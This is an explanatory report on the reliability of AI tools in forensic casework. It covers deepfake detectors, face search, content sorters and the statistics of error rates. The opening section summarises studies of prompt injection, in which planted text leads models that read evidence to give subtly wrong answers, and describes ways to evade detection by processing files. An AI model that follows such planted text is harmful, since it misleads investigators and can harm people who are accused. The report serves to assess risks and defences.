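Newer models resist simple attacks much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

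These figures depend on what the attacker wants the model to do. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared planted instructions that obviously abandon the user's task with instructions that ask for a normal-looking but incorrect answer, such as an otherwise accurate announcement with the wrong starting time. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on tasks such as answering questions about a document or summarising it.

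| Model | Instruction that abandons the task | Instruction to give a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9% | 35.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5% | 51.3% |

A suspect would usually want the second kind of error, such as a summary that moves the warehouse visit to another evening. The researchers did not adapt the instructions to each model, and they told every model that the document was untrusted. But they ran the models with little or no reasoning, and the models might have done better with more.

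An attacker who can practise is even more dangerous. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), 16 cooperating AI agents made up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios, trying to get a model to take an action unrelated to its task. The most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted in 66 scenarios. Three open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash), which anyone can download, each resisted in only one. The researchers tested the Gemini models without their usual separate safeguards, so the complete products may do better.

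A suspect cannot make 320 attempts on a police system, but he could practise on his own copy of an open-weight model. Laboratories have good reason to use such models, because they can run them offline without sending sensitive evidence to an outside company. Nakajima focused on them for this reason. A laboratory that protects its data this way may be using a model that is easier to attack and that the suspect can study in advance.

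### Defences

The simplest defence is to mark the evidence as untrusted data and tell the model not to follow any instructions in it. In a test by Kim and colleagues, this reduced the attack success rate from 31.3% to 0.6% without making the model worse at labelling ordinary messages. It does much less against subtler attacks. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested planted text that tampers with the user's task without replacing it. Marking lowered the attack success rate from 23.2% to 22.1% for DeepSeek V3.1 and from 11.1% to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The cover stories in Canale's test also worked on models that had been told to treat every field as untrusted, since a model can treat a false statement as data and still believe it.

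Injection detectors have the same limitation. DataSentinel, for example, gives a model a test instruction and raises an alarm if the examined text diverts the model from it. Breitinger and colleagues point out that a false claim contains no instruction, so it doesn't trigger the alarm. Detectors and other defences can also fail against attackers who adapt to them. Kurakin and colleagues summarise a 2025 study that bypassed twelve defences, raising attack success rates from nearly zero to over 90%. Filters that block known phrases are weaker still, because an attacker can reword the message.

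Requiring answers in a fixed format worked well for Nakajima but less well for Pandey and Bhujang. In their classification test, marking the log fields as untrusted cut the success rate of false authority claims from 68% to 15%. When they also restricted the model to a few permitted answers, the rate was 33%. A fixed format prevents the model from giving a misleading explanation, but the model can still choose the wrong option.

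Limiting permissions is more dependable because it does not rely on the model's judgement. David C recommends giving a model that reads someone's text no more privileges than that person has. A suspect may not write files on a police computer or use its network, so a model reading his phone should not be able to either. If the model must record its findings, Breitinger and colleagues suggest a tool that can write only to a folder for that case. Disconnecting the computer from the network would have stopped their third attack completely. But Nakajima notes that restricted permissions do not prevent planted text from hiding evidence or misdirecting the investigation, which may be what a suspect wants most.

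False conclusions are easier to prevent if the model can check the evidence itself. Breitinger and colleagues tested only one of their proposed defences, a tool that let the model view the photographs. It stopped the first attack on one of the two models they tried, gemma-4-12b, whose output then flagged that the note contradicted the photographs. This defence would not help against a false claim that nothing else in the evidence contradicts.

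None of these tests measured prompt injection in a commercial forensic product. Sanna and colleagues tested commercial tools, but only on how well they classified pictures and chats. It is also unknown how often a model would come across a planted note among the tens of thousands of files on a real phone, or how often examiners would notice the resulting error. A laboratory can test its own installation. Breitinger and colleagues propose giving the system a known, harmless instruction before it processes any evidence, to see whether its combination of model, software and attached tools follows it. If it does, the system is vulnerable, but passing the test would not show that it can resist a better-written attack.

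## Errors when casework differs from the training data

Any trained model can fail even on material that nobody has tampered with. The usual cause is distribution shift, a mismatch between the case material and the training data. People who tamper with evidence can also exploit this mismatch. For example, a forger who knows that a detector performs poorly on compressed video can compress a forged video to evade detection.

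### How case material can differ

Training data consists of inputs, such as photographs, paired with labels, such as "real" or "generated". Casework can differ from training data in the inputs, in the proportions of the labels, or in how inputs relate to labels.

The inputs in casework can differ from those in the training data. For example, developers may train a detector of cloned voices on clean English recordings, and an examiner may then use it on a Czech phone call with a television on in the background. The recording is still either cloned or genuine, but the detector was not trained to distinguish the two under these conditions.

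The proportion of fakes in casework can differ from that in the training data, even if every individual file resembles the training data. Suppose a detector catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of real pictures. On a test set of 500 fakes and 500 real pictures, it flags 400 fakes and 50 real pictures, so 89% of its flags are correct. On a phone with 500 fakes among 50,000 pictures, it flags 400 fakes and 4,950 real pictures, so only 7% of its flags are correct, even though its error rates haven't changed.

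Finally, the same input may need a different label in casework than in the training data. A message about bringing flour to a party is harmless in most chats, but not among people who use "flour" to mean cocaine. Training a chat classifier on more ordinary conversations would not help, because "flour" has its usual meaning in them. Camera attribution has a similar problem, because a high noise score that used to indicate a particular phone may now indicate only processing that many phones share.

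### Learning the wrong difference

During training, software adjusts the model f to make its average loss on the n training examples as small as possible:

average loss = (1/n) × Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an example, yᵢ is its label, and L is the loss, the same measure of error that an attacker tries to raise. Training can lead the model to use any difference between the two classes that lowers this average, even one unrelated to forgery.

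If the real pictures in a training set are all JPEG files and the generated ones are all uncompressed, compression separates the classes perfectly, while the generator's actual traces might separate only 90% of the pictures. A model that relies on compression will therefore have the lower loss. It will also do very well in testing if the test pictures come from the same collection, because they have the same flaw. In casework, it may pass a generated picture as real because a messaging app saved it as a JPEG, and flag a genuine photograph because someone took an uncompressed screenshot of it.

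GenImage is a widely used collection of millions of real and generated pictures. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* cites later work showing that differences in compression and resolution had distorted the results on it. A detector can therefore score highly on GenImage partly by picking up these differences rather than signs that a picture was generated.

A model can also learn features specific to particular generators. Many image generators first produce a compact numerical description of a picture, then use a second network, the decoder, to expand it to full size. In one test of 21 generators, the BitMind company's detector, described in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, had an area under the curve (AUC) of at least 0.999 on every generator of this type, but only 0.856 on Hourglass, which creates the pixels directly. BitMind's researchers suspect that the detector partly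 relies on traces left by the decoder. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the detector also recognised pictures from some generators without such a decoder.

### Detectors outside the laboratory

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how much worse detectors perform on material that people share online. The researchers collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that users of social media or a free detection service had flagged as possibly fake in 2024. The material came from 88 websites and included 52 languages. The table shows the AUC of nine published detectors, first on the data from their original publications and then on the new collection. For the last column, the researchers retrained each detector on 60% of the new collection and tested it on the rest.

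| Detector | Original test data | Deepfake-Eval-2024 | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT (video) | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| FTCN (video) | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Styleflow (video) | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| AASIST (audio) | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| RawNet2 (audio) | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| P3 (audio) | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| UFD (images) | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| DistilDIRE (images) | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
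| NPR (images) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so most of these detectors could barely tell real from fake, and AASIST did worse than guessing. Chandra and colleagues report that AUC fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although the video figures in the table imply an average fall of about 41%.

Retraining greatly improved the audio detectors, which suggests that their main problem was the training data and not the design of the networks. The image detectors improved much less, probably because fewer than 1,200 images were available for retraining.

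Two of the video detectors were 21% less accurate on clips that seemed to come from diffusion models, the technology behind Sora and similar generators. Retraining them on such clips reduced the gap to 5%. The retrained detectors were still 17% less accurate than on other videos when only some of the faces were fake, and 35% less accurate when the alteration was somewhere other than a face. Most video detectors are designed to detect manipulated faces and classify the whole clip as either real or fake, so they may miss a weapon added to genuine footage of a suspect.

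Commercial products did better. Among versions from December 2024, the most accurate product for each medium correctly classified 78% of videos, 89% of audio clips and 82% of images. The best image detector rarely flagged a real picture as fake, but it missed 29% of the fakes. Chandra and colleagues estimate that trained analysts would reach at least 90% accuracy, based on how often their own labellers agreed. However, those labellers could search the web for the original picture or video, while the detectors had only the file, so the comparison reflects the value of tracing a file's origin more than people's ability to spot fakes by eye.

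The collection is probably harder to classify than typical social media content, because people tended to submit items they could not judge for themselves. Disputed evidence reaches an examiner for the same reason, so the collection is a reasonable stand-in for it. The audio results are less certain because of how the researchers labelled recordings they could not trace to a source. They labelled such a recording fake only if it had audible signs of forgery and at least two commercial detectors classified it as fake, a rule that favours the commercial detectors.

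### What regular updates can do

Developers can retrain their detectors as new generators appear. BitMind does this through a continuous competition that rewards some participants for fakes that fool the current detectors and others for better detectors. In July 2026, it published an evaluation of the April 2026 version.

This version had an AUC of 0.9999 on GenImage, but on Deepfake-Eval-2024 its AUC was 0.915 for images and 0.822 for video. At the default threshold, the video detector caught 224 of 385 fakes and wrongly flagged 59 of 429 real clips. When BitMind's researchers set the threshold so that only 1% of real clips were flagged, the detector caught 24% of the fakes. A court would presumably want a false-positive rate at least that low, and at that setting a negative result is very weak evidence that a video is genuine.

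Material from social media is not always hard to classify, though. The same version had an AUC of at least 0.997 on generated pictures from Reddit, Twitter and Facebook in another collection, WildRF. Performance depends on how closely the case material resembles the training data, which cannot be judged from the label "real-world" on a test set.

Updating the tool improved its performance on output from recent generators. For images, the AUC rose from 0.842 in the November 2025 version to 0.902 in the April 2026 version, and for video it rose from 0.864 to 0.936. The newer version had been trained on other output from these generators, so the comparison measures the benefit of updating rather than the ability to recognise something new. In a separate test, the April version caught 92% of the fake images and 80% of the fake videos that participants had made more than two months after it was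 finished. The test included no real material, so it could not measure the false-positive rate.

BitMind tested its own product and reported both unfavorable and favorable results. For a laboratory, the results mean that a detector's date matters almost as much as its name, because an error rate measured on one version may be too high for the next version and too low for fakes made with later generators.

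### Commercial detectors and political deepfakes

For *Fit for Purpose?* (2025), Lin, Lin and colleagues tested commercial detectors in September 2025 on 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political deepfakes that had circulated online, mostly in the United States. Most of the items were fake, so a program that labelled everything "fake" would have been right about 86% of the images and 82% of the videos. Only four of the nine image detectors beat that, and none of the three video detectors did. The image detectors' accuracy ranged from 49% to 94%.

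The published rates for video fit a set of 141 fakes and 32 real videos, a slightly different split from the one given elsewhere in the paper. From these it is possible to work out the errors of the two detectors that accepted every video:

| Detector | Accuracy | Fakes missed | Real videos flagged as fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "fake" | 81.5% | 0 of 141 | 32 of 32 |
| AI or Not | 75.1% | 24 of 141 | 19 of 32 |
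| Hive Moderation | 44.5% | 93 of 141 | 3 of 32 |

Hive missed two thirds of the fake videos and rarely flagged a real one. The paper's discussion wrongly describes Hive's 66% error rate as a tendency to flag real videos as fake. In the paper's own results, the same measure is 0% for a model that calls everything fake. AI or Not did often flag real videos, 19 of 32, but with so few real videos the true rate could be much higher or lower.

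Despite its low accuracy, Hive had the highest AUC of the three commercial video detectors, at 0.78. It usually gave fakes higher scores than real videos, but most fakes still scored below 0.5. Hive returned only a probability for each video, and Lin and colleagues chose 0.5 as the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught more fakes. But an examiner can find the right threshold only by testing the tool on similar videos already known to be real or fake, and Lin and colleagues point out that ordinary users rarely have such videos.

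BitMind's detector had the same problem with pictures in which only one area was generated. Its AUC was between 0.98 and 0.99 on output from four programs that fill in part of a picture, but at the default threshold it caught only 41% to 53% of these pictures. With an AUC that high, a laboratory with suitable test material can correct the failure by moving the threshold, which would not work for a detector with an AUC near 0.5.

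### Ordinary processing as an attack

An attacker can deliberately cause distribution shift by laundering a file through ordinary processing. Anyone can shrink a picture, upload it to a social network and download it again, or play a recording through a loudspeaker and re-record it. These steps weaken the traces that a detector relies on and add others that may be absent from its training data.

*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* reports how simple processing affected the detection of swapped faces. The table gives the AUC of BitMind's detector and three older ones. "Enhanced" pictures went through software that sharpens and restores faces.

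| Detector | Unprocessed | Shrunk to 128 pixels | JPEG compression | Enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBI | 0.857 | 0.361 | 0.747 | 0.751 |
| CADDM | 0.690 | 0.594 | 0.626 | 0.570 |
| MAT | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.892 | 0.793 |
| BitMind | 0.936 | 0.799 | 0.855 | 0.996 |

Shrinking the pictures made SBI, the best of the older detectors on unprocessed pictures, much worse than guessing. But compression made MAT more accurate, and enhancement helped BitMind's detector recognise the fakes almost perfectly, perhaps because the enhancement software left traces. A suspect who does not know which detector the laboratory uses therefore cannot tell whether a given kind of processing will help him or expose him.

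Processing the files again may also have little effect. Lin and colleagues compressed, blurred, rotated and recoloured their political deepfakes, and the AUC of most of the published detectors changed by less than 10%. They suggest that the files had already been processed so heavily on social media that further processing made little difference. The detectors' AUC was also low before these changes, which left less room for it to fall.

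Forgers can also exploit weaknesses in audio detectors. In tests by Chandra and colleagues, retrained detectors were 18% less accurate on clips with background music, mostly because they missed more fakes. Makers of deepfakes often add music anyway. The detectors were also 7% less accurate on languages other than English, a weakness a forger can exploit without altering the file.

This kind of attack is hard to prove. A change computed to fool a detector has no innocent purpose, but a compressed picture without metadata looks the same whether a forger was hiding signs of editing or a relative simply forwarded it. The examiner can usually only report that the file's history makes the detector unreliable and ask for an earlier copy.

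### A court tool whose detectors could not agree

A Canadian project has run into these problems while building a free, open-source detector for courts. The tool combines several leading algorithms that vote on whether an item is AI-generated, according to *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is 'challenging'* (2026), a Canadian Press report carried by CityNews. Maura Grossman of the University of Waterloo, who co-directs the project, had tried the tool in two real situations by October 2026. Both times, the algorithms disagreed too much to be useful.

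Grossman attributes part of the difficulty to how a file changes before a trial. A social network compresses a picture and usually strips its metadata, and the data changes again each time someone emails or forwards it. By the time someone sues over the picture, perhaps three years later, the original is probably gone.

Combining detectors can compensate for the weaknesses of individual ones. BitMind's image detector averages the scores of four networks. When tested separately on 31 kinds of fakes, each network did poorly on at least one kind, and one had an AUC of only 0.21 on a well-known set of swapped faces. The average of all four never fell below an AUC of 0.85. On shrunken or compressed faces, however, the average did worse than the best single network, because the other networks' scores had become so unreliable that they made the average less accurate. Combining detectors is therefore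 least likely to help with files that have been shared many times.

Two attempts are too few to judge the Canadian tool, and the project had about a year left. An open disagreement is also better than a confident mistake, because the court can see that it shouldn't rely on the software. Grossman now expects that no single tool will be enough and that an expert will still have to explain any conclusion in court. The next phase will involve police and policymakers.

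### Grapes labelled as drugs

Content sorters have to process an even wider range of material than authenticity detectors, because a phone can hold drawings, stickers, screenshots and scans as well as photographs. Sanna and colleagues focused on such unusual inputs when they tested Magnet AI and Excire Photo AI.

The researchers tested Magnet AI on four groups of 50 pictures, including photographs of real nudity, manga drawings and clothes with naked bodies printed on them. The tool missed some of the real nudity, although those pictures resembled the ones it detected in content, size and lighting. It also missed some clothes printed with very realistic bodies, but tagged others that a person would immediately recognise as printed shirts. The researchers suspect that it responds to the amount of exposed skin. NudeNet, a free program that looks for particular body parts, identified all the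 pictures of clothes correctly.

They also wrote three chats on an Android phone about sex, drugs and weapons, each with more than 100 messages. Magnet AI found all the drug pictures in them, but it also labelled as drugs stickers and default images already on the phone, including a picture of grapes. Its chat analysis flagged no messages. The feature looks only for sexual conversations and attempts to lure a victim, so it is less surprising that it missed the messages about drugs and weapons, but it also missed the 50 messages about sex.

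Excire Photo AI can search a collection for a celebrity by name or for faces similar to a selected one. A search for Brad Pitt returned three genuine pictures and two deepfakes of him, and left out three other deepfakes. A search for the name of one of his children returned another deepfake of Pitt and two pictures of unrelated people. A search for a singer who had had cosmetic surgery returned pictures of her from before and after the operation, but also pictures of two other celebrities.

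With only 50 pictures in a group, a tool that misses five could have a true miss rate of anywhere from about 3% to 22% on similar pictures. The tests also date from 2024, and both products may have changed since. Sanna and colleagues conclude that criminals could hide material from such tools, but they did not compute adversarial examples against the tools. They cite a 2018 study that used computed changes to evade a now-unavailable version of Image Analyzer, a commercial program that flags offensive pictures.

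### From a face search to a wrongful arrest

Wrong matches have the most serious consequences when police search for a face. Suppose the warehouse photograph came from a surveillance camera in poor light. If a comparison network learned mainly from clear portraits, the feature vector it computes from a few dark, blurred pixels depends less on the person and more on the blur and the lighting. The suspect's own custody picture may no longer score above a threshold chosen for good photographs, and lowering the threshold produces more false matches.

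A network may also be worse at telling members of a group apart if its training data included few of them. Suppose it wrongly matches one in 10,000 pairs of people in most groups but one in 1,000 pairs in this one. At the same threshold, a search of 20,000 pictures from this group would then return about 20 strangers instead of two. British police chiefs briefly raised the threshold for searches of the national database because of such a disparity.

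Checking the result by eye is a weaker safeguard than it seems. The software picks the most similar face out of thousands, so the candidate will usually resemble the person in the photograph even if he is someone else. An officer who notices the resemblance has only confirmed the similarity that the software selected for. Evidence that does not depend on appearance, such as where the candidate was at the time, is a much better check.

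ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes the case of Alain Vizcay Osorio. A detective in Florence, Kentucky, was looking for the person who had presented an allegedly fraudulent cheque at a bank, and a face search pointed to Osorio. According to his complaint, the police department's policy allowed officers to use such a match only as a lead, but the detective failed to verify Osorio's identity adequately. Police arrested Osorio in 2024 and jailed him. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after he showed that he had not been at the bank when the cheque was presented.

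Osorio then sued the detective for false arrest and malicious prosecution. In November 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, ruling that the Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge did not decide whether the detective acted as Osorio alleges.

Other people have spent much longer in jail. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* reports that US Marshals arrested a 50-year-old woman named Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025, while she was looking after four young children. She is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million. According to McConvey (2026), in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, her complaint alleges that Fargo police treated the face match as sufficient grounds for arrest without any corroborating evidence.

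CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. The true number is probably higher, because a case becomes known only if the person arrested learns that a face search was involved and someone makes it public. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of searches and the number of arrests that followed from them. According to the complaints in the Kentucky and North Dakota cases, the software's mistake led to an arrest because police did not check the match against other evidence.

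## How error rates and evidential weight are measured

Measuring a forensic tool's error rate requires a validation study, in which researchers test the tool on items whose true answers they already know. Wrongful arrests show that face searches go wrong, but not how often. Validation studies can also show how much weight a single result deserves as evidence.

### Testing on known answers

Researchers can be surest of the correct answers when they make the test items themselves, for example by taking photographs with a particular phone, recording volunteers or generating fakes. Material from the internet looks more like casework, but someone has to label it, and wrong labels distort the measured error rate.

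The test items should also resemble those in the case. If the face in the warehouse photograph is small and badly lit, the laboratory should test its comparison software on small, badly lit faces. *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence* argues that such testing is the only way to know how well a system performs under the conditions of the case. It quotes a 2016 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), which called an examiner's statement that two samples are similar "scientifically meaningless" without appropriate estimates of accuracy.

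Developers must not have trained the tool on the test items or on closely related ones. In *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026), Negroni, Wang and colleagues split their recordings by speaker, so that no voice appeared in both the training and validation sets. Researchers can split photographs by camera or scene. A public benchmark is a weaker test, because developers may have trained on it or kept adjusting the tool until it scored well.

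Testing should be blind, meaning the people being tested do not know the answers. Ideally, they also do not know that it is a test, because knowing may make examiners more cautious. A laboratory can hide the test by mixing prepared items into its normal caseload. For software, someone outside the development team can keep the test items secret until the version being tested is final.

Researchers should report error rates separately for each condition. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1 of 900 original photographs and 20 of 100 photographs sent through a messaging app. Its overall false-positive rate is 2.1%, but the rate is 0.1% for originals and 20% for forwarded photographs. An examiner with a forwarded photograph needs the 20% figure.

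Calls to validate forensic voice comparison under casework conditions go back to the 1960s, according to *Validations of an alpha version of the E3 Forensic Speech Science System*. Between 2016 and 2019, a special issue of the journal *Speech Communication* published tests of several systems on the same recordings, which reflected the conditions of a real case. A 2021 consensus statement, with 13 authors and seven further supporters, addressed how to decide whether a system is good enough for a court to use its output. It advised practitioners to test systems on speakers from the relevant population, in recordings like those in the case.

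A review announced in ronin4n6labs' *New White Paper* (2026) found that current methods of detecting AI-generated video do not meet the standards for forensic use.

### How sure a measured rate is

The false-positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of items that should not have been flagged or matched. The false-negative rate is the number of misses divided by the number of items that should have been flagged or matched. Studies estimate both rates from a sample, so they should report each with a confidence interval, a range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result. If researchers repeated the study many times, at least 95% of their 95% intervals would contain the true rate.

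One error in 100 trials gives an error rate of 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.03% to 5.4%. At the same error rate, the interval narrows to 0.5% to 1.8% with 1,000 trials and 0.8% to 1.2% with 10,000. In the test of political deepfakes, AI or Not wrongly flagged 19 of 32 real videos, or 59%, with a 95% confidence interval of 41% to 76%.

A study with no errors does not show that the error rate is zero. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, researchers ask which rate p would produce n clean trials only 5% of the time:

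(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a tool makes no errors in 300 trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on its error rate is about 1%, because a tool with that error rate would still have about a 5% chance of completing all 300 without a mistake. For n error-free trials, the limit is roughly 3 ÷ n, so showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without an error.

The trials also have to be independent. If a detector's 300 test items are ten frames from each of 30 videos, it may get all ten frames of a video right for the same reason. In the worst case, the study effectively has only 30 independent trials, and the upper limit on the detector's error rate is nearly 10%.

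The best-known forensic example is a black-box study of fingerprint examiners, meaning it recorded their conclusions but not how they reached them. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. Among prints the examiners considered good enough for an identification, they wrongly declared a match in 6 of 4,083 comparisons of different fingers (0.1%) and wrongly excluded a match in 450 of 5,969 comparisons of the same finger (7.5%). *Results from a Black-Box Study for Digital Forensic Examiners* (Guttman, Laamanen and colleagues, 2022) reports a later NIST study that applied this approach to computer and phone evidence.

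PCAST used the upper limit of the confidence interval instead of the measured rate. It concluded that false fingerprint matches could be as frequent as one in 306, based on the 2011 study, or one in 18, based on a smaller Miami-Dade study in which many of the errors may have been clerical. The upper limit is the more cautious choice when a false match could convict someone, but it is not the most likely rate.

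### Why most hits can be wrong

False hits can far outnumber true ones when relevant files are rare. If 20 of 50,000 files are relevant, a tool that finds 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others returns 19 true hits and about 500 false ones. That many false hits may be acceptable for triage, but a flag is weak evidence that a particular file is relevant.

The same calculation can be written as odds:

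odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

Before the search, the odds that a given file is relevant are 20 to 49,980, or about 1 to 2,500. The tool flags 95% of relevant files and 1% of irrelevant ones, so the likelihood ratio of a flag is 95 ÷ 1 = 95. After a flag, the odds are 95 to 2,500, or about 1 to 26. The flag makes a file much more likely to be relevant, but the file is still probably irrelevant.

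For half of its hits to be right, the tool could wrongly flag no more than about one in 2,600 irrelevant files. Confirming a rate that low would take nearly 8,000 trials without a false positive.

### Turning a score into a likelihood ratio

A flag carries the same weight whether the score only just passed the threshold or passed it easily. A likelihood ratio can instead use the score itself:

LR = how probable this score is if hypothesis 1 is true ÷ how probable it is if hypothesis 2 is true

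The second hypothesis must be defined as carefully as the first. *From understanding to justifying* explains that in voice comparison, the second hypothesis is that the voices belong to two different people from the relevant population. If the caller was clearly a young man from Prague, using elderly women from Brno as the comparison population would make ordinary similarities between the suspect and the caller look like strong evidence.

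To convert scores, researchers run the tool on known examples of both kinds, fit a curve to each group's scores and compare the heights of the curves at the score in the case. One method that Negroni and colleagues used assumes two bell curves with the same spread σ. It gives a simple formula:

log LR = a × s + b, where a = (μ₁ − μ₀) ÷ σ² and b = −a × (μ₁ + μ₀) ÷ 2

Here s is the score, μ₁ is the average score of fakes, μ₀ is the average score of genuine recordings, and log is the natural logarithm. Suppose fakes average 2, genuine recordings average 0, and the spread is 1. Then a is 2 and b is −2. A score of 1 is halfway between the two averages and gives a likelihood ratio of 1, which favours neither side. A score of 2 gives a ratio of 7.4, and a score of 3 gives 55.

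Now suppose the recording in the case is a noisy phone call, and genuine calls of this kind score 1 on average instead of 0. The correct likelihood ratio for a score of 2 is then only 1.6. A laboratory that converted the score using clean recordings would report 7.4, more than four times the correct value, even though the detector had worked exactly as before.

Calibration is how closely the strength of evidence a tool reports matches how often the tool is right at that strength. In a well-calibrated system, a likelihood ratio of 100 in favour of "fake" turns up 100 times as often among fakes as among genuine recordings. The AUC and the equal error rate do not detect poor calibration, because they depend only on the order of the scores. If a system squared all its likelihood ratios, turning 100 into 10,000, both measures would stay the same.

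### The cost of a confident mistake

Researchers commonly measure calibration with the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr, which also takes into account how well the system separates the two groups. For a comparison of two samples, the formula is:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-source pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-source pairs]

A lower log-likelihood-ratio cost (Cllr) is better. A system that always reports a likelihood ratio of 1 provides no information and has a Cllr of 1, because log₂(2) = 1. A strong likelihood ratio adds almost nothing to Cllr when it supports the correct hypothesis, but one that supports the wrong hypothesis adds more the stronger it is.

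The table gives the Cllr for an imaginary test with ten same-source pairs and ten different-source pairs. "Correct at 100" means that same-source pairs receive a likelihood ratio of 100 and different-source pairs receive 1/100.

| Answers | Cllr |
|---|---|
| All 20 pairs receive a ratio of 1 | 1.00 |
| All correct at 10 | 0.14 |
| All correct at 100 | 0.01 |
| 19 correct at 100, one different-source pair receives 100 | 0.35 |
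| 19 correct at 100, one different-source pair receives 10,000 | 0.68 |
| 19 correct at 100, one different-source pair receives 1,000,000 | 1.01 |

The last three systems make the same single mistake and are all 95% accurate, but the one that was wrong by a factor of a million scores slightly worse overall than a system that never provides useful information. This heavy penalty suits forensic work because a court may discount a weak false match but is unlikely to discount one reported as a million to one.

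### Calibrating a detector of synthetic speech

Negroni and colleagues applied these ideas to a detector made of five small networks. Each looks for one flaw of synthetic speech, such as jumps in pitch or an overly smooth sound. The researchers converted each network's score into a log-likelihood ratio and added the five together, so an examiner can see which flaw contributed most to the result. Adding them is valid only if the flaws occur independently. If two networks respond to the same flaw, the sum counts it twice.

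The researchers tried four sources of calibration data, two conversion methods and sample sizes from 10 to 1,000 fakes per attack. Only one source, which pooled several kinds of real synthetic speech and used the same pool for all five networks, brought the Cllr below 1. The number of recordings hardly mattered. The best setup used 50 fakes per attack and had a Cllr of 0.638, with an equal error rate of 19.76%. That is far too high for the detector's output to decide a case, and the researchers describe the work as exploratory. The calibration data included other recordings of three of the ten kinds of fake in the test, which probably improved the results.

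Better separation did not always produce better likelihood ratios. Using only the strongest of the five results gave an equal error rate of 22.22% and a Cllr of 0.855. A learned weighting reduced the equal error rate to 21.54% but raised the Cllr to 0.907.

The calibration also worked poorly on recordings made elsewhere. On SpoofCeleb, a collection of speech recorded outside the studio, the network for overly smooth speech scored genuine recordings as slightly more synthetic than fakes, with average log-likelihood ratios of 0.31 and 0.24 respectively.

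In a further experiment, the researchers deliberately added a sixth network that measured only the length of silences, a known quirk of the test collection. The equal error rate dropped to around 12%, and for one kind of fake the average log-likelihood ratio rose above 2, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of more than 7. These gains came from how the collection was made, but a laboratory that looked only at the summary figures would have mistaken them for better detection of fakes.

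### Whether "inconclusive" is an error

Fingerprint and firearms examiners can usually answer "inconclusive" as well as "same source" or "different source". How a study counts inconclusive answers can greatly change its error rate. In the 2011 study, examiners judged 455 of the 4,083 comparisons of different fingers inconclusive.

| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Calculation | False-positive rate |
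|---|---|---|
| Counted as acceptable | 6 ÷ 4,083 | 0.15% |
| Left out | 6 ÷ 3,628 | 0.17% |
| Counted as errors | 461 ÷ 4,083 | 11.3% |

PCAST left "inconclusive" answers out of its error rate calculations. Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, reviewed eight papers that disagree about how to treat these answers. Dror and Langenburg worried in 2019 that answering "inconclusive" gives examiners an "easy way out" of hard comparisons. In 2020, Dror and Scurich proposed counting the answer as an error whenever the evidence was good enough for a firm conclusion. Arkes and Koehler replied that an examiner who answers "inconclusive" has made no claim about the source and so cannot be right or wrong about it.

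Dror and Scurich's proposal requires someone to decide when the evidence was good enough, and experts often disagree about that. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons* notes that handwriting examiners have no precise criteria for making this decision. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* describes a study in which 13 firearms examiners were unanimous on only 7 of 20 comparisons, and another in which 23 fingerprint examiners agreed on the value of 48% of 520 matching pairs. Majorities can also be wrong. In a study of palm prints, 45 identifications contradicted a consensus that the prints came from different people.

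Swofford and colleagues prefer to report a table of how often each answer occurs for each true state, so that inconclusive answers don't have to be labeled correct or incorrect. They imagine one method that always answers "inconclusive" and another that is always right. Both have error rates of zero, but only the full table shows that the first is useless. This seems the best solution because readers can use the table to calculate other error rates.

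Each answer can have its own likelihood ratio. Suppose examiners answer "inconclusive" for 20% of same-source pairs and 40% of different-source pairs. The likelihood ratio is 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5, so the answer slightly favours the suspect. In *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023) found that examiners made few errors but often answered "inconclusive", and that these answers were a sign that the cartridge cases came from different guns. The researchers want prosecutors to disclose such results to the defence.

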